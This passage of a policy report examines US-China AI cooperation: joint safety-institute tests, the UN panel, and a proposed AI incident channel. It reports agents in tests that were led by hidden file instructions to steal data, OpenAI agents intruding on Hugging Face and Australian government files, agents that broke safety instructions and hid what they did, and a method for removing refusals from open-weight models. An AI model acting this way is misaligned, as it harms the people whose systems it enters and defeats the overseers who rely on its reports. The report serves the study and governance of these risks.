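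The pilot is the most useful of the three for anyone who hopes that American and Chinese testers might one day check each other's work. The three leading institutes gave Llama the same set of school mathematics problems, each with eight worked examples. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Americans measured 96.4 per cent correct answers, the British 94.8 and Singapore only 89.9. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different code to extract the final number. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

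The reading comprehension scores differed because the two teams tested the model differently, not because either made a mistake. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The British team used a plain question with no reasoning, and the model scored 73.3. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things because only the American team gave the model help.

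The testers were close allies who met every week, and they were testing a public model on easy problems. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory tested the same DeepSeek model separately and got scores six points apart, each might suspect the other of bias. They could not rule out an ordinary bug unless they shared their code.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language test, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Human annotators checked the verdicts of a model that acted as judge. Safeguards in all the languages stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English level. In Mandarin and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning but still supplied part of the harmful instructions. Most results came from a single run with few annotators, so small differences between languages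 mean little.

The agent test was the largest. In Singapore's half, each agent received a task and simulated tools, such as an email program. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to steal data. In English, agents passed about 40 per cent of the time. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best results in any language were about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with up to 99 per cent in the earlier test of conversation.

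However, not every failure in this test was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The models acting as judges disagreed with human annotators on 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were usually too lenient. In the cybersecurity half, faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

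The United States launched the network but seems to have taken part in only the first of its three published tests. The reports on the other two, the language test and the agent test, list every member except the United States.

### A new name and a new American mandate

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science behind testing.

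Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to develop guidelines for secure AI and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The network's 2024 mission statement referred to a common understanding of risks and did not mention rivals. An American delegate with the new instructions would find it hard to vote to admit a Chinese member.

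The network finished its first guide to good practice at its Seoul meeting in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, which is for outside testers, covers choosing a benchmark, getting a model to perform at its best, keeping records and finding bugs. Much of it addresses problems that the pilot exposed 20 months earlier.

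However, the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). Those are the tests that would show whether a model resists shutdown or breaks out of a sandbox. The network's members plan to cover agents next.

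Groups outside the network have begun to use its results. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, cites the Singapore-led joint tests in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safeguards can weaken in other languages. The citation does not prove that any company changed its model.

### China's counterpart

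A group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit. It describes its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Its website was at first only in English, which suggests that its founders mainly had a foreign audience in mind.

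CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, as IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes. Its members keep their own employers and tasks, whereas a state institute such as Britain's has its own staff and a government department behind it. This lets CnAISDA draw on some of the best Chinese researchers without hiring anyone, but when a member runs a test, it is hard to say whether CnAISDA did it. No budget or staff figures are publicly known. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, agrees that CnAISDA brings together leading experts but sees obstacles to turning that into influence.

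The best reason to admit China to the institutes' network is the bug in the pilot. Testers who work apart can reach different scores without knowing why, and membership would give Chinese and Western teams a routine way to find the cause. Membership would also put few secrets at risk, because the published tests relied mostly on public benchmarks and open-weight models. Singapore has put the data from the language test online, so a Chinese laboratory can already repeat much of it alone.

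Chinese testers would bring native Mandarin to the network, but this is a weaker reason to include China than it seems, because Singapore and Australia already covered Mandarin in the network's tests. The network has a greater need for help with Telugu and Hindi, which it tested without an Indian member.

Opponents of admitting CnAISDA can object that it may be unable to commit the Cyberspace Administration of China or a company such as Moonshot. The other members would then be sharing their working methods with a body that could promise little in return. Members also discuss unpublished work, and advice on bringing out a model's full abilities could help its developers as much as its testers. Admission might also drive out the United States, whose institute, CAISI, has the closest links with the leading American companies. Under CAISI's present mandate, that risk is probably enough to rule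 out admission.

China could take part in the network's work without becoming a full member. Scientists from governments outside the network attended its first meeting in San Francisco. The members could invite Chinese testers to compare results on one open-weight model without giving them a vote.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it on 16 July 2026. The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of those six belongs to the institutes' network. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization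 in Shanghai* (2026), but the UN does not run the new body.

WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. A treaty gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than the institutes' network, whose members only issued a joint statement. Such agreements usually take effect after enough signatories have ratified them, so the signing does not show that WAICO is operating. Xinhua's report gives no budget, staff or opening date.

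The agreement's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but most of the detail around it concerns development. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and pledged cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). These are China's pledges, and WAICO may or may not carry them out. In the same speech, Xi objected to stretching national security to cover AI, an objection China often makes to American chip controls.

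Training is probably more useful to many signatories than a test of frontier models. A ministry in Laos has no frontier model to test, but it has to decide which foreign systems to allow in schools and banks, and trained staff would help it decide. The offer also benefits China, because officials who learn on Chinese models may well buy them later. WAICO also gives Beijing votes for its view that every country has a right to the technology.

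The Trump administration had made its general attitude to such bodies clear before anyone signed the agreement of July 2026. In its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's proposal, it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Neither statement was a response to the agreement, but together they leave almost no chance that the United States will join under Trump.

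WAICO has no known joint test, safety standard or incident exercise, but it is only months old, and the institutes' network took 20 months to produce one guide. WAICO's hiring will be a better early sign of whether it intends to test models or mainly organise courses.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing evidence and reports on it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy. Neither covers military uses.

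In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. China was among the 117 countries that voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though its members include American scientists.

The panel's members serve for three years and do not represent any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They come from 37 countries, according to remarks to reporters by the journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, quoted in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She added that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific agreement. This makes the findings cautious,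 but harder for a government to dismiss as one faction's view.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the skills to assess the most capable models. The first Global Dialogue discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and a fuller edition is due in 2027.

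On 21 September the panel released a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had long said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said all three had now come together outside a laboratory, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

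This brief may be the most useful thing any of these bodies has done for US-China cooperation, because Chinese officials who distrust warnings from Anthropic can read the same warning from a panel that China voted for. Bengio's presence weakens this effect a little, since he also leads the International AI Safety Report and was known for such warnings before the panel existed. The panel also has no laboratory, so it cannot test a model to settle a dispute.

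### Do separate clubs split standards?

The UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Rival bodies are unlikely to be the main cause of these problems, because the institutes' network has published one guide, WAICO has published no known standard, and American and Chinese delegates still work together in the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.

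The guide is also public, so a laboratory in Shanghai can follow it. But China's testers do not take part in the discussions behind it, in which members compare code and work out why their results differ. This kind of split is not visible in the documents, and may become apparent only when two governments need to agree quickly on what a test result means.

An open split is most likely over agents, because the network is about to work on tests for them while China is drafting its own mandatory standard. If one side counted an agent as stopped when it gave no further answers, and the other only when every process it had started had ended, the same agent could pass in one country and fail in the other. Companies would then have to test twice. During an incident, one government could report an agent as under control while the other considered it still running.

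### Do small groups get more done?

The joint tests give this claim some support. Three institutes completed the pilot in about two months. After the agent test showed that agents mishandle private data even when nobody is attacking them, two members, Singapore and South Korea, ran their own follow-up. They tested agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and published the results as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

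A small club can concentrate the work among a few members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the documented role of every member in the three joint tests. The institutes that led a test always ran the models too. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test and analysed results in Kiswahili, but no record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. China would be unlikely to accept a role annotating Mandarin answers, and a second country that expected to lead would make the club slower.

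The UN panel has also worked quickly. It produced its preliminary report within five months of its appointment, and its brief on Hugging Face about ten weeks after the attack. The General Assembly gives the panel legitimacy, but the panel's 40 members do not have to clear their findings with 193 governments, which partly explains its speed.

Group size therefore seems to matter more than trust for much of this work. The pilot needed weekly calls and shared code, but its model and benchmarks were public, and nobody had to reveal a secret. Some knowledge already passes between the groups through Qinghua Lu, an Australian researcher who contributed to the language and agent tests and also sits on the UN panel. Trust becomes essential when testers want an unreleased model or instructions for a dangerous attack, and membership in the institutes' network does not guarantee it. Britain coordinates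 that network, yet Anthropic reportedly declined to give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before release.

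## Government talks and the AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their leaders discussed AI in Lima that November, and again in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. In Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. As of early December 2026, neither government seems to have announced who would receive the warnings.

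### Geneva and Lima

At their meeting in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold the Geneva talks. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. The teams met on 14 May 2024 and issued separate accounts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

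The Lima meeting on 16 November 2024 produced a firmer commitment. Both governments published nearly the same sentence, saying that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither can check that the other is keeping this commitment, and it covers only the final decision, so a president could still have six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. But because both governments put it in writing, it is a useful standard for judging what came later.

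### Two names for one dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the May and September meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, the details of which came in September.

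Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that these discussions were part of wider trade consultations. The Chinese team in Geneva had come from the foreign ministry. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the new talks, and both have far more power than the Geneva negotiators had, though neither is a specialist in AI.

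Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He said China felt the same way. Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House announced the results on the night of 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing published its own list on 26 September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages on AI, which match almost word for word except in the places shown here.

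| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use "AI".

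Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole field of AI, while researchers usually keep the word for a system far more capable than any human. The difference is harmless most of the time. But if the two governments signed a document about "SI incidents", an official who did not want to report an embarrassing failure could say that the agent involved was far from superintelligent. The simplest remedy is to define an incident by what happened, regardless of how capable the system was.

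Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set limits on the dialogue, saying that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune (2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). An incident line between the two governments should be acceptable to both, since it would neither create a world body nor limit AI development.

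### What Bessent promised in November, and whether anyone has met

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

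The exchange on testing would be new, and so far only the United States expects it. In September China agreed only to exchange views on risks and benefits. The testing exchange could still be useful because both countries' own testing has gaps. Officials could compare how they test agents without showing each other unreleased models.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. The two governments promised a "next" exchange, which implies that they counted an earlier one. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, describes the September talks under He and Bessent as the first session and gives 27 November as the date of the next. No other report gives the November date, and neither government seems to have confirmed that the session took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent told his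 New York audience the work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue. Officials have talked about AI, but no meeting of the dialogue under its own name, with a published agenda or a list of participants, has been confirmed.

### Shenzhen and the military claim

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel, testing or weapons.

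Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on much more. In Rediff's (2026) wording, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared that week.

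Xi's sentence is broad enough to include military AI, so the two accounts do not contradict each other. But Bessent runs the Treasury, which does not control weapons, and he was speaking on television about someone else's conversation. The Lima commitment is much narrower but much better supported, because both governments published it.

Bessent's wording also leaves a lot open. He spoke of "any" military decisions and then of "major" actions, which are different promises. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target would also be "involved" in the decision, but would have little control over it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies.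 He agrees with the principle, but fears that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

At the White House on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In a Fox News interview reported in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, he said that both leaders wanted reasonable rules for safety, a different position from leaving everything "exactly where it is". Yet at the regional summit the same week, he had opposed any global regulation that might stifle the technology. Chinese officials recorded a general call from Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence", but no specific mechanism, according to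 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What an incident channel needs

The September agreement on the channel is one sentence long. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Arab48 notes in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) that the White House also did not say which agencies would run it. For the channel to work, the two governments would have to answer at least six questions.

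**What counts as an incident?** Arab48 reports that before the summit, Bessent mentioned agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. According to Stan, the American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Chinese officials might want to add deepfakes that spread political rumours, which came first on State Security Minister Chen Yixin's list of AI risks. Washington would probably refuse to treat political speech as an emergency. A narrow definition would avoid that dispute. For example, it could cover only cases in which an AI system enters outside computers without permission, and either some of those computers are in the other country or the operator cannot confirm that the system has stopped.

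A government could reasonably promise to send a first notice within a day of learning that an AI incident has probably happened, and to send corrections afterwards. A 24-hour deadline counted from the incident itself would be impossible to meet if nobody noticed the incident for a month, while counting from the end of a full investigation would allow endless delay.

Each government would have to decide which agency receives incident reports. The Treasury leads the talks for Washington, but it is not the obvious agency to handle urgent reports at any hour. A State Department centre that has exchanged arms-control notices with Moscow around the clock since 1988 could take on this job too. Beijing would have to choose among the Cyberspace Administration, the foreign ministry and the Ministry of State Security. American companies would be most reluctant to see their information go to State Security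 because it is an intelligence service.

**What does the notice contain?** A first notice can be short. This one is invented:

> At about 03:00 UTC, an AI agent in a test at an American company began entering outside computers without permission. At least two of those computers are in Guangdong, and their addresses are attached. The company has stopped the test but cannot rule out that copies of the agent remain. The United States government did not order this activity. We will send the next update in six hours.

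The notice above reveals nothing about how the model works. The software flaw that the agent used to get in is harder to share safely, because a government that learns of it can exploit it before anyone fixes it. American and Chinese intelligence services both collect such flaws. The sender could tell the software's maker first, so that it can prepare a fix, and give the other government only the signs of intrusion to look for.

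The recipient may doubt a notice that an AI caused an intrusion by accident, because a government would say the same thing if its own hackers had been caught. The addresses and times in the notice make it more credible, since the recipient can compare them with its own records. A history of accurate notices about minor events also helps. A notice is also more credible if it arrives before the recipient has found the intruder, because a guilty government would usually prefer to keep quiet and hope to avoid detection. The agreement should say that sending a notice does not admit legal responsibility. Otherwise, lawyers will delay the first notice until it is too late to be useful.

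### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that rang

Reporters have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a direct teletype link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the link. Written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of misheard words and angry outbursts. American operators sent the first test message on 30 August.

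The hotline helped during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so the Soviets had an explanation if they saw American warplanes heading for the fighting. An AI notice would similarly explain an alarming event before the other side has to guess.

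In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. This agreement is probably the best model for an AI channel because it specified which incidents had to be reported, whereas the 1963 hotline only gave the two governments a way to talk.

China and the United States set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, but these hotlines have a poor record.

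- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call from him for about a week.
- In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. For hours, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to answer.
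- In February 2023 the American military shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic coast. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and Beijing refused. It later said that the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere.

The hotline equipment worked each time. Chinese officials often see a hotline as something that good relations make possible, and they worry that a reliable one would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. An official on duty may also be unwilling to speak before the Party leadership has settled its position. At the September summit the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests both know the problem remains.

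An AI channel could survive this habit better than a military one. A president who calls after a collision needs someone to answer and negotiate, while a written notice listing computer addresses only has to be read and passed to technicians. The Chinese side could stay silent for a week and still disconnect the affected machines on the first day. Negotiators would do well to promise that notices will be delivered and received, and to leave conversation optional.

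### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to the Australian government. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Australia is a close ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it every day, so the delay was not due to the lack of a communication channel between the two governments.

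OpenAI learned of the breach in August, partway through the 84 days, and the Australian government remained unaware for the rest of that period. The exact day OpenAI learned is uncertain, so the table covers both the earliest and latest possible dates, assuming the rules shown apply fully to this kind of breach.

| | OpenAI learned on 1 August | OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Days before the company knew | 44 | 74 |
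| Days between the company's discovery and Canberra's | 40 | 10 |
| Saved if the company had to tell Canberra within 72 hours | 37 | 7 |
| Saved if the company had 15 days | 25 | 0 |
| Saved if the company had 72 hours to tell Washington, and Washington had 24 hours to tell Canberra | 36 | 6 |

A government channel on its own can save only the time between American officials learning of a breach and Australian officials learning of it. There seems to be no public date for when American officials heard about this one. If they heard at the same time as the Australians, or later, even the best channel would have saved no time. Most or all of the wait in August and September was therefore a problem for company reporting rules to address.

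Most of the delay came in the 44 to 74 days before discovery, which no reporting deadline could have shortened. The length of that period depended on how closely OpenAI monitored its own agents. A deadline that runs from discovery can even give a company a reason to monitor its agents less closely. Governments that want earlier warnings would need to require developers to record what their agents do on outside computers and to review those records promptly.

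California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. But the reports go to state officials, who are not required to tell foreign victims. Both laws also focus on catastrophic harm, so developers might not have to report an agent that only opened some files. The federal government might then never learn of the incident, and so could not pass on a warning.

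The channel would have been far more useful if the files had been in Beijing rather than Canberra. OpenAI blocks Chinese developers from its service and has no obvious contact in the Chinese government. Chinese technicians who found the intrusion themselves would have seen activity coming from the United States and would reasonably have suspected an American intelligence service. The two governments have few other ways to clear up such a mistake. The channel would still have depended on OpenAI noticing the intrusion and telling Washington.

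Disclosure would be no easier if a Chinese company's agent opened American government files. Chinese regulators might learn of it quickly, since they tightly control domestic companies. But they would then have to admit to Washington that a Chinese system had broken in, and Beijing routinely denies accusations of hacking. A rule that treats accidents by private companies separately from acts of state would make the admission easier.

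### Substance or summit theatre

Those who think the talks are substantive can point to the nearly identical promises the two governments published about the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in Washington, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The leaders still discussed AI safety in Shenzhen three days after the new chip rule, although the rule gave Beijing an easy excuse to drop the subject. By contrast, China suspended military contacts in 2022 over a politician's visit to Taiwan and refused Austin's call in 2023 over a balloon. Trump's public position has also moved, from wanting no change in September to announcing joint guardrails in November.

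A Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. He meant this as a description of American self-interest, but it is also a reason to expect the channel to last, because sharing a warning about a runaway agent does not reduce that lead.

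There is also a strong case that the talks are for show. The news agency AFP judged the September visit to be more pomp than substance, in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by KJZZ, found that Trump's November trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking. The claim about military decisions is not in writing, and the guardrails have no content. The two leaders could easily embrace at an airport and endorse human control without giving anything up. Trump may also be less able to keep his promises. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump's room to do so had shrunk after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

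A comparison with 1963 slightly favours the sceptics. Washington and Moscow took 71 days to set up a working hotline after signing the agreement, over cables that ran halfway round the world. The AI channel was 71 days old on 5 December 2026, with no public sign that anyone had sent a message through it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 agreement included technical details that negotiators had spent months preparing. The AI channel could also exist without having been announced. But a secure electronic link between two offices takes an afternoon to set up, so the two governments mostly just have to decide which offices to connect.

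The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi will attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any result on AI would probably come from the bilateral meeting.

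Neither government seems to have published an AI agenda for Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and that plan could include the channel. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, so trade may take up most of the time in Miami. The governments could name the two offices and exchange a test message without a new law, a concession on chips or an agreement on what to call the technology.

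## Safety research that rivals could share, and ways to check an agreement

An incident warning can help even if neither government learns anything about the other's models, but joint research or any limit on development would require each side to reveal more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange good testing practices, so officials will have to decide what they can safely share.

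### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways in which joint research could harm a country that takes part:

- The research could make AI systems more dangerous everywhere. Some safety methods also improve performance, including the common technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.
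- It could help the rival more than the country itself. A country that believes it is ahead has the most to fear from this.
- It could expose other secrets. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

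Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on model evaluations or infrastructure such as a joint computer cluster. Verification methods let outsiders confirm something that a system's owner already knows and has declared, such as how much computing power a training run used, without improving anyone's model. Protocols are written versions of procedures that all sides already understand.

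A shared computing cluster can train a harmful model as easily as a safe one. Evaluators look for ways to bring out a model's full abilities, and developers can use the same methods. For example, asking models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

This ranking is based more on argument than on experience with real projects, and it has exceptions. A country could help design a verification tool and leave a flaw in it that later makes that country's cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws. They also warn that governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

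Many American and Chinese scientists already work together. Chinese institutions were the most frequent foreign partners of American AI safety researchers from 2017 to 2022, when the data end, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

### The tests applied to four items

Bucknall and colleagues judged broad areas of research. The table's verdicts on four specific items are inferences from their criteria.

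| | Avoids advancing dangerous capabilities? | Avoids helping the rival more? | Keeps other secrets? | Gives no opening for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing protocol | Yes | Yes, if it omits ways to bring out a model's full ability | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability method | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if researchers demonstrate it on an open-weight model | Doubtful |
| Dataset of dangerous biology questions | Doubtful | No | No | No |
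| Method for auditing chip use | Yes | Yes | Only if it reveals little about the hardware and the building | Only if both sides can examine the design |

A testing protocol might require developers to test every new model for cyberattack skills before any customer can use it, and to log each test. Neither country would reveal anything sensitive by agreeing to that. Agreeing on how much help testers should give a model is harder, because specifying the help reveals techniques that improve models. But if the protocol doesn't specify it, the scores can't be compared, as the American and British institutes' pilot test showed. The two countries could agree on the details for harmless public tasks and let each side set its own for dangerous ones.

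Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It might one day show that a model is deceiving its testers, which would benefit both countries. But it can also help attackers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many open-weight chat models depend on a single pattern of internal activity, and that removing this pattern largely stops the refusals. Much interpretability research is already public, and withholding a published method from Chinese colleagues protects nothing. It is harder to decide whether to share unpublished methods that a company developed on its own closed model.

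The biology dataset fails most clearly. Readers could learn which steps experts consider difficult from questions and answers about making a virus more contagious, and anyone building a dangerous model could use its score to measure progress. The two governments could instead exchange subject headings and pass marks. They might also run secret questions on a rival's model inside a sealed computing environment that reveals only the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

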